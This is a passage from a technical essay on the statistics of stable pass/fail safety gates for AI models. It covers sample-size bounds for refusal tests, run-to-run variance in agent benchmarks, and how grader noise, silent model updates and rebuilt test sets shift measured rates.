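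Stopping early saves more prompts as the developer asks for more stability. Reducing the flip chance to 1% takes 3.7 million prompts with a fixed sample. A test that pauses at 37,000, 148,000, 592,000 and 2.4 million prompts, with a stopping distance that starts at 0.25 points and halves each time, needs about 510,000 on average. Models well outside the band need even fewer. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the test practically always stops at the first pause.

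These are averages over r, and all teams share the same r. If r falls close to the model's true rate, every team that repeats the test has to run the full sample. A developer therefore has to be able to run the full sample, even though it is unlikely to need to.

### Why fewer items cannot be enough

Once a rule's random choices are fixed, the rule fails the model half the time at some true rate in the band, and two runs often disagree at nearby rates too. This happens because a limited number of items cannot distinguish such close rates, and Hopkins and colleagues derive the lower bound from this limit.

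Suppose a friend picks one of two coins at random and tosses it n times. The first coin has exactly the rate at which the rule fails half of all models, and the second has a slightly higher rate. If the rule failed the second coin at least 60% of the time, we could use its verdict to guess which coin the friend picked and be right at least 55% of the time. But if the two rates differ by only a small fraction of a standard error, the tosses contain less than 0.0002 bits of information about the choice, which is too little for anyone to guess right even 51% of the time. The rule must therefore fail the two coins almost equally often.

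The unstable stretch is therefore at least some fraction of σ wide, and a true rate drawn at random from the band falls in it with probability of order σ/g. A ρ-replicable rule must keep this probability at or below about ρ, so σ can be at most of order ρg. Since σ is roughly √(p/n), n must be at least of order q0/(g²ρ²). If p0 is less than a hundredth of q0, σ varies too much across the band for this step, so the proof instead draws the true rate from a distribution that is denser near the bottom of the band.

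A similar calculation gives an actual number for the refusal test. The fixed and random thresholds had the same total instability, an area of about 1.13σ under the graph of flip chance against true rate. No accurate rule with a fixed number of items can have less. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to tell two given rates apart is to compare the count of bad responses with a threshold. No rule's chance of failing a model can therefore climb faster, as the true rate rises, than that of a simple threshold gate. Spreading an area of 1.13σ over a band of width g gives an average height of 1.13σ/g, and the flip chance must be at least that high at some true rate. For ρ-replicability, then,

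n ≥ 4p(1 − p) / (πρ²g²), approximately,

with p near the middle of the band. For the gate from 2% to 4%, this is about 37,000 items for a flip chance of 5% and 926,000 for 1%. The calculation assumes that δ is small and that measured rates are close to normally distributed.

The developer's suspicion is therefore partly right. The refusal test uses four times the minimum number of prompts because it draws r from only the middle half of the band. If r came from the whole band, 50,000 prompts would keep the flip chance at or below 5% for every true rate, and no rule that runs a fixed number of items can do this with many fewer. But a model with a true rate of exactly 4% would then pass about 1.7% of the time, averaged over draws of r.

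Rules that can stop early also need a minimum number of items on average. Suppose a rule uses A items on average. A team could cut off any run that reaches A/ρ items and finish with an ordinary test. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ρ of runs are that long, so the cut would make the rule only slightly less stable. The new rule would never use much more than A/ρ items, so A/ρ must be at least of order q0/(g²ρ²), and A must be at least of order q0/(g²ρ).

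### Every rule is a score and a random number

The bounds cover every possible rule, including ones that use shared randomness in elaborate ways. The canonical form of Aamand and colleagues, their conversion of any replicable pass/fail test into a random-threshold test, makes this easier to see. The converted test compares one uniform random number with a score for the set of responses X:

f(X) = the share of the original rule's random choices that fail the model on X.

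Aamand and colleagues then average the score f(X) over all orders of the responses. Independent items are equally likely to arrive in any order, so averaging leaves the accuracy unchanged and cannot make two runs differ more. If the grader marks each response only as good or bad, the averaged score depends only on the number of bad responses. Every replicable gate on n items then reduces to a list of n + 1 scores, one for each possible count, and a single random number.

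Aamand and colleagues note that the score can be very hard to compute for a complicated rule, but this doesn't affect a lower bound on the number of items. The conversion to canonical form also preserves only the maximum number of items. Computing the score of an early-stopping rule takes the whole sample, so the conversion loses the average saving from stopping early. Early stopping is still a real improvement, but it changes only when a run ends, not what kind of verdict is possible.

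The canonical form leads to a second proof of the lower bound, which uses a chain of true rates from p0 to q0. If a rule is ρ-replicable, the scores of two runs on the same model differ by at most ρ on average, so most scores lie close to the model's average score. If n is so small that neighbouring rates in the chain produce largely overlapping data, some scores must be close to both neighbours' averages, so those averages differ by at most 20ρ. An accurate rule's average score must be at most 1/3 at p0 and at least 2/3 at q0. If the chain has too few links, steps of at most 20ρ can't add up to that increase, so n must be large enough for the data to distinguish at least one pair of neighbours.

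The chain has about 1/ρ links, each about ρg wide, and distinguishing rates that close together takes on the order of q0/(ρ²g²) items. If ρ is 5%, this suggests about twenty links of 0.1 percentage points each for the gate from 2% to 4%. The standard error falls to the width of one link at about 29,000 items, close to the minimum of 37,000 calculated above. The published theorem has much looser constants and applies only for ρ up to 0.1%, where its chain has just three links.

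The chain argument also works for questions other than a coin's bias, since it requires only that neighbouring cases be hard to tell apart. Some of these questions need fewer extra samples for a stable answer. A test of whether data are spread evenly over a very large number of categories, for example, needs a sample size whose main term grows with 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ². For a gate on a single failure rate, that term still grows with 1/ρ².

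### Why a short list of outputs does not help

Sharing r is the awkward part of a replicable gate, but list replicability, another definition of stability, doesn't require it. In *The Price of List Replicability*, Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that estimate the biases of one or more coins. An algorithm is list replicable if, for each set of true biases, there is a short list of accurate answers that almost always contains its output. The list may depend on the true biases but not on the sample or any random choice.

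A single reported rate can easily be limited to two likely values across reruns. If every team rounds its measured rate to the nearest half percentage point, a model with a true rate of 3.2% will almost always get 3.0% or 3.5%, provided the sample is large. Guaranteeing one value for every model is impossible, because the usual answer has to change somewhere as the true rate moves, and reruns near that point can disagree. No fixed threshold gives stable verdicts for the same reason.

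The definition is not useful for pass/fail verdicts. A list of two contains both verdicts, so inside the ambiguous band every gate satisfies the definition, even one that tosses a fair coin. A list of one would require the same verdict in nearly every run at every true rate, which no accurate gate can achieve without shared randomness. Applying a cut-off to the rounded rate doesn't help either, because with a cut-off at 3.2%, reports of 3.0% and 3.5% would lead to opposite verdicts.

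List replicability is more useful when a team reports many rates at once. If the team rounds 20 rates separately and every rate lies near a rounding boundary, the combined report can take about a million different values. More careful rounding reduces that to 21, the smallest number possible. Chen and colleagues prove that achieving this minimum for d rates requires on the order of d² tosses in total, up to logarithmic factors, compared with order d for ordinary estimation. With only one rate, no extra tosses of this kind are needed.

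Other work from 2026 does not change the bounds for the coin problem. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* and *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* examine how short a list can be when an algorithm learns a classifier. In *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the number of examples a replicable algorithm needs to learn a classifier from perfectly labelled data grows only with 1/ρ, even in the worst case. For a pass/fail verdict on a failure rate, the lower bound of order 1/ρ² rules out such slow growth.

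## Agent tests with few tasks

The bounds so far depend on the number of independent test items, which a refusal test can increase by sampling more prompts. An agent test gives a model tools and a task with many steps, such as repairing a program. It is harder to enlarge because each task needs a working environment and a way to check the result. Many suites therefore have only a few hundred tasks. Teams that want a steadier score run the same tasks again, but this removes only part of the noise.

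### The same tasks, run again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real program, and automated tests check whether the fix works. The study paired each of three models (Qwen3-32B, its coding variant DeepSWE-preview, and the larger Devstral-2) with each of two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. Each of the six pairs attempted all 500 tasks ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature zero.

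The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Devstral-2 on the simpler scaffold at temperature zero had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%. A gate with a fixed threshold between those scores would have passed this agent on some runs and failed it on others. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

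Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in two, although ten runs are too few to establish a real increase. In *The Instability of Safety*, temperature zero more than halved the flip rate of refusals. But rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and an agent builds on its own earlier words over many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero that were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased the next thought differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

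Individual tasks switch between pass and fail far more often than one would expect from the total score. At its usual temperature, Devstral-2 on the simpler scaffold solved about 76% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49% all five times, so about 27% of tasks passed on some attempts and failed on others.

In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) found a lower figure for shorter tasks. They tested ten models five times each on 28 tasks, in which a model writes or interprets files for particle-physics software in a single response. A fixed program marked the answers, so the grader added no noise. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 49 (17.5%) did not get the same verdict in all five runs. The number of tasks a model passed varied by at most three, which is almost 11 percentage points in a suite of 28. Llama 3.3 70B passed 13 tasks in its worst run and 16 in its best,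 so a threshold at half the tasks would have given opposite verdicts in those two runs.

### Why subsets of one pool look too stable

A team with a single pool of tasks might try to estimate how much a model's score would change on new tasks by scoring it on random subsets of the pool. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) did this with XiangqiBench, 119 Chinese chess endgames that an agent has to win against a chess engine. Gemini 3.1 Pro played each position three times and won 22.1% of its games. Across 1,000 random selections of 10 positions, the middle 95% of scores ran from 3.3% to 43.3%. With 100 positions, they ran from 19.7% to 24.3%.

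Most of that narrowing comes from overlap. Any two selections of 100 positions from a pool of 119 share at least 81, and if the team selected all 119, the range would shrink to zero. Drawing m tasks from a pool of M without repeats multiplies the standard error from the choice of tasks by √(1 − m/M), which is 0.40 here. Removing that factor gives a range of about 16% to 28% for scores on 100 new positions of the same kind. Chai and colleagues warn that their ranges describe variation within the collection and are not confidence intervals for new positions.

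All 60,000 coding runs used the same 500 tasks, so none of the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points comes from the choice of tasks.

Teams that use the same suite don't always run the same tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the group leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems, and that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5. A model that solves 275 of 500 tasks scores 55.0%. If it fails all 23 of the tasks OpenAI left out, removing them raises its score to 57.7%.

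### Two sources of variance

Suppose a team draws n tasks independently and runs each one k times. The model solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the average of pᵢ over all possible tasks is the true rate p. Let T be the variance of pᵢ between tasks, and let R be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures the model's own randomness. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the measured rate:

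σ² = T/n + R/(nk).

Adding new tasks increases n and reduces both terms, while reruns increase k and reduce only the term with R. Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points in a simulation with 20 tasks run 20 times each. Treating the 400 outcomes as independent would have given 2.5 points.

T is the average of pᵢ² minus p², and R is p minus the average of pᵢ², so they add up to p(1 − p). With one run per task, the standard error is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n), however the variance splits between T and R. A model with no randomness would get the same score every time on the same tasks, but its score would vary across new sets of tasks as much as the score of a model with randomness and the same p.

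Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much noise came from the choice of questions and how much from the models' random sampling, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Sampling usually contributed more. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from sampling. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of that from sampling.

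These results concern the difference between two models on the same questions, so they may not favour reruns for a gate, which compares one model with a threshold. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels when the scores are subtracted. It does not cancel when only one model is tested. For a single model, Wang finds that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits the success rates on individual questions well. Under this distribution, the model almost always solves many questions and almost never solves many others. The distribution implies that T and R are equal, each half of p(1 − p).

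The coding runs are consistent with this estimate. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so the variance between runs is R/500, and dividing R by p(1 − p) gives the share of the total variance that comes from the model's randomness. This share ranges from about 20% to 90% across configurations and averages 49%. Ten runs give only a rough standard deviation, so the average is more reliable than the figure for any single configuration.

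The variance splits very differently in other tests. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It solved 42 every time and never solved six, so only two varied between attempts. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 86 questions from GAIA, a test that requires tools and several steps of reasoning. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) covers a small coding agent, and *EVA-Bench* (2026) covers agents that talk with users by voice.

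| Test | Tasks | Success rate | Share of variance from the model's own randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks, *cua-speedrun* | 50 | 87% | 7% |
| GPT-5 on GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues | 86 | 54% | 26% |
| Small coding agent, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 128 | 20% | 34% |
| Three models on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 16% to 64% | 49% on average |
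| Gemini 3.1 Pro on XiangqiBench, Chai and colleagues | 119 | 22% | 63% |
| Voice agents, *EVA-Bench* | – | – | 69% to 73%, including grader noise |

Reruns help most in the tests at the bottom of the table. For GPT-6 Astra on the computer tasks, reruns would barely change the uncertainty about new tasks.

### A capability gate from 50% to 60%

Suppose a gate must pass a model whose true success rate on dangerous tasks is 50% or less and must fail one whose rate is 60% or more. The developer draws r from the middle half of this band, between 52.5% and 57.5%, so w is 5 points. The model's true rate is 55%.

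With 500 independent tasks, each run once, σ is 2.2 points. That is enough for ordinary accuracy, since a threshold fixed at 55% gives the right verdict about 99% of the time at either end of the band. But for this model, two runs on separate sets of 500 tasks disagree 50% of the time with the fixed threshold and 39% of the time with the random one. (The formula 1.13σ/w is too rough for so large a σ.)

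| Independent tasks, each run once | σ, in points | Flip chance with a random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 47% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 16% |
| 12,600 | 0.44 | 10% |
| 50,400 | 0.22 | 5% |

Adding new tasks reduces flips more than rerunning the same ones. If T and R are equal, running 500 tasks ten times each lowers the flip chance from 39% to 34%. Unlimited reruns would lower it only to 33%, the same as running 1,000 tasks once. Using the same 5,000 runs on 5,000 different tasks would lower it to 16%. Mustahsan and colleagues advise teams with a fixed budget to use as many different tasks as possible and to repeat tasks only when they have no new ones left.

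However many times each task is rerun, the test also needs a minimum number of tasks. Reducing the chance of a flip to 10% takes at least 6,300 tasks if T is half of the variance, and about 9,400 if it is three quarters, as it was for GPT-5 on GAIA. That experiment measured a success rate of 54.2% over 5,504 runs. But it had only 86 questions, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 44.9% to 63.5%, which contains the whole ambiguous band.

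If two teams agree to use the same 500 tasks, T no longer causes disagreement between them. If T and R are equal and the model's success rate on those tasks is 55%, about 13 runs per task are enough to reduce the chance of a flip to 10%. The verdict is then stable, but it applies only to those 500 tasks. The model's success rate on them typically differs from its true rate by about 1.6 points, and both teams share that error.

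### How many tasks there are

Wang notes that leading agent tests often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, has fewer than 100. Some tests of dangerous capabilities are even smaller. Cybench, a 2024 collection of hacking exercises, has 40 tasks, and RE-Bench, which tests whether agents can do AI research engineering, has seven.

The gate would need more than 300 times as many tasks as Cybench has. With only 40 tasks, the gate's verdict on the model at 55% flips 49% of the time, so the random threshold barely helps. A suite this small can't achieve even ordinary accuracy. With 100 tasks and a threshold fixed at 55%, a model that must fail because its true rate is 60% still passes about 18% of the time.

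The number of tasks is a bigger obstacle than the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues did almost five times as many runs as the gate needs, but on only 500 tasks. Dangerous-capability tasks that take an agent hours or days would cost more per run.

One defence of small suites is that their tasks are too hard to solve by luck. Wang gives the example of a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. A developer could likewise fail a model for a single success on a sufficiently dangerous task. Such a success is strong evidence of the ability, but the verdict can still flip on a rerun. If a model solves each of ten such tasks with probability 6.7%, it solves at least one in half of all runs. Wang also argues that once a model has some successes, a small suite of hard tasks has to meet the usual statistical standards.

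### Tasks that share a source

The figure of 12,600 is for independent tasks, but tasks in a suite often come from a few sources. The SWE-bench Verified tasks come from familiar open-source Python projects (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Of the 119 XiangqiBench positions, 116 come from one classical book. A model that knows a project well is likely to do better on every task from it, so a second task from that project adds less information than a task from a new source.

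Suppose each source supplies s tasks, and the outcomes of two tasks from the same source have correlation c. Then n tasks are worth only

n / (1 + (s − 1)c)

independent ones. For example, if 500 tasks come from ten projects and c is 0.05, they are worth about 145, and the gate's flip chance rises from 39% to 46%. Adding more tasks from the same ten projects helps little, because their value can never exceed 10/0.05, or 200 independent tasks. The equivalent of 12,600 independent tasks would require at least 630 projects.

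Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b in five business settings, such as retail and banking support, with about 100 tasks in each. Its success rate ranged from 46% to 64% across settings. These results imply a standard error of roughly 1.5 points for the overall rate if a second test used new tasks from the same five settings. If it used five new settings, the spread among these five suggests a standard error of about 3.3 points, though five settings are too few for a precise figure.

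The effect of a shared source therefore depends on whether the second team draws new projects or only new tasks. If both teams take the same number of tasks from the same ten projects, the difficulty of each project affects both scores equally and does not make the verdicts differ. If the second team chooses new projects, those projects may be harder or easier than the first ten, which can make the verdicts differ. A developer who promises a stable verdict has to specify which kind of rerun the promise covers.

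### Could a program generate the tasks?

Some test suites already generate new versions of their tasks automatically. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks for agents that operate a phone, and a program randomly fills in each task's details. The experiments in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) use new details in every run. A program like this could easily supply 12,600 versions.

But versions of one task share a source, as tasks from one software project do. If outcomes on two versions of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 116 tasks are equivalent to at most 232 independent tasks, however many versions each one has. This limit applies when a second team would start from different basic tasks.

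The versions do add some information. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 controlling robots, found that different layouts of the same task varied noticeably in difficulty. The researchers therefore chose the layouts in advance and used the same ones for every system they compared. They also repeated only the least predictable tasks, and their 111 attempts gave a steadier overall score than the 126 needed to run all 42 tasks three times. This works well for comparing designs, but because the tasks stay fixed, it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about new tasks.

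A developer could instead define the true rate as the model's success rate over everything the program can generate from its 116 basic tasks. Every team would then draw fresh versions from the same known source, as in the refusal test. If each team used every basic task equally often, differences in difficulty between the basic tasks would no longer cause disagreement. With a correlation of 0.5, the gate would need about 6,300 versions for a 10% flip chance, which is 54 or 55 per basic task. The verdict would apply only to those 116 kinds of task, and the developer would still have to show that they represent the dangerous ability well enough to base a release decision on them.

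## An automated safety grader, and reruns that change the experiment

In the refusal test, a grader marks every response, and the calculations so far have taken its marks as given. Real graders sometimes mark the same response differently, and a provider can replace a grader between two runs. A random threshold can handle inconsistent marking with a modest increase in test items, but no number of items is enough to handle a change of grader.

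### A grader that disagrees with itself

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested the grader in aisev, the open-source evaluation tool of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool calls its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applies its default temperature of 1.0. On items near the border between pass and fail, verdicts from 20 identical runs disagreed up to about 50% of the time, the rate expected from coin tosses.

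Setting the temperature to 0 reduced these flips but did not end them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. One or two of the seven borderline items still changed verdict, even when the grader was limited to its single most likely next word. Some newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer support the temperature setting, so their users can't take this precaution.

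Seven borderline items don't show how often a whole gate flips, and graders can be much more consistent on other material. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four graders answer yes/no questions about the output of two human-resources applications. Repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, although the graders' stated reasons often changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies that found same-verdict rates above 95% at temperature 0 and as low as 70% at temperature 1.

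The tested model's responses also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt counted as flipped if a model's five responses to it at the same temperature did not all get the same label. The flip rates mentioned earlier, 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, are averages over the four models.

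A single try misjudged 7.6% of prompts (7.5% in the results of the October 2026 revision), but this figure covers only one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and pools all temperatures. The rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

Some of the flips came from the grader rather than the model. When a model produced exactly the same text twice, the grader gave the two copies different labels 0.44% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B.

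### Random grading errors need few extra items

Suppose the grader marks response i as unacceptable with probability gᵢ. The average of gᵢ over all possible requests and responses is the rate this grader would report over endlessly many items. That rate is the true rate p for the gate, because the gate uses only the grader's marks.

The standard error depends only on p and n, as it does for agent tasks run once each, no matter how much of the randomness comes from the request, the response or the grader's mark. The chance of a flip with a random threshold is therefore still about 1.13σ/w.

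Setting the grader's temperature to 0 therefore doesn't make two teams with fresh items agree more often, unless it also changes p. It helps mainly when a second team regrades stored responses, because the grader's randomness is then the only source of disagreement.

Grading every response many times and averaging the marks would save some items, but probably not many. Two marks of the same response disagree with probability 2gᵢ(1 − gᵢ), so the variance the grader adds is half the rate at which it disagrees with itself. For Qwen 2.5 7B, that is about 0.018. The model refused 81.3% of the time, so if anything short of a refusal counts as a failure, the total variance of a mark, p(1 − p), is about 0.15. The grader's randomness accounts for roughly 12% of that total, and for about 1% with Llama 3.1 8B. These shares could be larger on responses that the models did not repeat word for word, since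 those may be harder to grade.

Random errors also move p. Suppose a model gives a bad response to 3% of requests, and the grader misses 10% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 0.5% of the acceptable ones. The rate it reports is then

0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.005 = 3.2%.

With a threshold range of 2.5% to 3.5%, keeping the chance of a flip at 5% takes about 157,000 prompts instead of 148,000. Two teams using this grader will agree as often as the developer intended, but their verdict will be based on the 3.2% rate the grader measures, which isn't necessarily the rate of harmful responses. To get a verdict about harmful responses, the developer has to compare the grader with careful human marking and adjust the threshold range to account for the difference.

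### Noise that looked like drift

A verdict that changes overnight may suggest that the provider has altered the grader. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested this with a model that ranked ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. They sent 100 requests, then resent them unchanged at least 24 hours later. They had required in advance that 99% of the rankings be identical, but only 78% were.

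The overnight wait made almost no difference. In a follow-up, Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. The same test on four providers gave same-day medians from 74% to 88%, and the medians for runs on different days were practically the same.

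A pass/fail grader would be less noisy than these figures suggest, because they count even a single swap among ten candidates as a disagreement. In the original overnight test, the two runs ordered 98.6% of candidate pairs the same way.

Running a grader on one's own computers reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. Zhu and Zhang also tried an open model with software designed to give the same result whatever else the server is processing. Excluding malformed answers, 98.7% of rankings matched when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests.

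A random threshold covers such noise if it affects each item independently. If a busy server makes the grader slightly harsher for an entire run, the whole measured rate moves. When these run-wide movements have standard deviation τ, the flip chance becomes

1.13 √(σ² + τ²) / w.

With τ at 0.1 percentage points and w at one point, about 11% of verdicts flip even with unlimited items. Zhu and Zhang measured how consistent the rankings were, not how harsh the grading was, so their results don't show how large τ is. A team can reduce τ by spreading the grading of each run over several days.

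### What a changed true rate costs

If the second team uses a newer grader or rebuilds the test set, its sample comes from a different source, so the replicability guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the true rate is p in the first run and p′ in the second, and both lie inside the threshold range. With enough items, each team measures its own rate almost exactly. The teams then disagree whenever r falls between p and p′, which happens with probability

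|p − p′| / w.

If a new grader moves the rate from 3.0% to 3.3% and the threshold range is one point wide, about 30% of draws give opposite verdicts:

| Prompts per run | Flip chance, both runs at 3.0% | Flip chance, one run at 3.0% and the other at 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37% | 39% |
| 37,000 | 10% | 30% |
| 148,000 | 5% | 30% |
| 3.7 million | 1% | 30% |

Sampling noise almost completely hides the effect of the new grader when the test uses 2,000 prompts. With 148,000 prompts, the chance of a flip is six times what the developer was aiming for with a sample that large. Adding more prompts cannot reduce it, because both teams are already measuring their own rates correctly.

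For a shift to have at most a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, it must be no more than a twentieth of the threshold range, or 0.05 points here. If the range were doubled to two points, the 0.3-point shift would have only a 15% chance of flipping the verdict, but the verdict would be less informative about the model.

Only the part of a shift that lies inside the threshold range can flip a verdict. A move from 1% to 2% flips no verdicts, because a model at either rate passes under every possible r. A move from 2% to 4% crosses the whole range, so it flips practically every verdict.

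If the developer has changed the tested model, a new test may rightly give a different verdict. But the gate's output looks the same whether the model, the grader or the test set has changed.

### How far graders move the rate

Two graders can agree on most responses and still produce very different non-refusal rates. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both labelled about 35,000 responses from two of the models. They agreed on 89.1% of the responses, but Llama labelled 13.0% as something other than a refusal, while Haiku labelled 19.6% that way. The disagreements produced this 6.6-point gap instead of cancelling out because, in most of them, Llama labelled the response a refusal and Haiku did not.

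Changing a grader's instructions can change the results even when the grader model stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet twelve different grading prompts. The reported rate of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. The average range across the six tested models was 13.4 points, and rewording the prompt without changing its structure produced an average range of 10.8 points. Each range is the gap between the highest and lowest rates, so the rates from two randomly chosen prompts would usually differ by less, but probably still by far more than 0.05 points.

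A small piece of code can have a similar effect. *FAER* (2026) replaced the rule that extracts a final number from a model's answer to a maths problem. On the same 512 stored answers, measured accuracy rose from 77.3% to 85.7%. The new rule marked 43 more answers correct and none of the previously correct ones wrong.

Another experiment in *FAER* shows that the rate can change little even when many marks change. A new prompt for the tested model changed the marks on 58 of the 512 problems, but 27 changed from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. The effect on a gate depends on the net change, so counting changed items can greatly overstate the shift.

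Upgrading a grader to a newer version can shift the rate too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared twelve graders, including five pairs of older and newer models, on 2,377 student essays. The average score shifted with all five upgrades. The largest shift, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered it by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Each version scored fairly consistently, so repeated calls to either one would not have revealed the change.

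Agreement among many graders does not rule out a shift in scores either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three human examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All the markers gave similar scores on ten of the answers. On the other five, the official rules did not settle how to mark an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits a decisive legal provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored close to the lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Replacing the strict examiner with almost any of these models would therefore raise the scores on such answers, even though the models largely agree with one another.

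A safety rubric can have the same kind of gap, for example if it has no rule for marking a refusal that still reveals a useful detail. Writing rules for such cases before the first run leaves a new grader less room to mark them differently.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A team may use the same model name in both runs and still get a different grader. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers serve their models) every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. These probabilities normally vary a little, so the researchers looked for jumps far outside the usual range.

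They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at a constant rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of at least one change in three months. Rates differed widely between providers. Endpoints at Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The method can't show whether a change would affect a grader's verdicts, so a detected change is only a reason for a team to look more closely.

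Most endpoints do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which tried its method on 131 endpoints, instead searches for inputs on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, so that even a tiny change in the model noticeably alters how often each one appears. A grader's marks are unstable on borderline responses for the same reason, so those responses are useful for detecting that the grader has changed but poor for estimating how much the overall rate has moved.

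Outsiders can't tell from providers' documentation whether a model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer model names with a date or version, but none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the served model is the one that was evaluated for safety. The technical details returned with each response are no more reliable. In Zhu and Zhang's overnight test, every recorded field stayed the same while 22 of the 100 rankings changed.

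Sometimes the old grader is no longer available. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured eight models through a commercial service, but the service withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can now repeat the study as specified.

### Rebuilt test sets

A second team that writes its own prompts to the same description also changes the source. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure closely, and image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. When the researchers instead chose the photographs whose labels human workers had confirmed most often, the average score rose by more than ten points, to slightly above the average on the original set.

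The size of the shift can depend on the model. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of school maths problems that matched the test GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the strongest models scored about the same on both. So no single correction would make scores on the two sets comparable. A 2025 benchmark, Putnam-AXIOM, changed the variables and constants in university competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the original problems and scored 19.6 points lower on the altered ones.

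For a refusal test, the mix of topics can move the rate by more than the gate allows. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with 5.9% of all prompts but with 45.9% of those about copyrighted material. Replacing one in every hundred prompts with a copyright request would raise the overall rate by at least 0.4 points. If both rates lay inside a one-point threshold range, a 0.4-point increase would flip 40% of verdicts. A description such as "harmful requests of various kinds" is too vague to keep two test sets within 0.05 points of each other.

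New prompts can also change how accurate the grader is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human labels on responses to adversarial attacks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The graders' accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack, tested model and grader. A rebuilt test set can therefore shift the reported rate by changing both the model's behaviour and the grader's errors.

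### Keeping both runs on the same true rate

The simplest way to keep the grader fixed is to store a copy of it and run that copy in every test. The copy must include the model's weights, the grading prompt, the sampling settings and the code that reads the grader's answer. It does not need to give the same mark every time, since the random threshold accounts for independent errors. Using a provider's dated model version is a weaker substitute, because the provider can still change the software around the model or withdraw the model.

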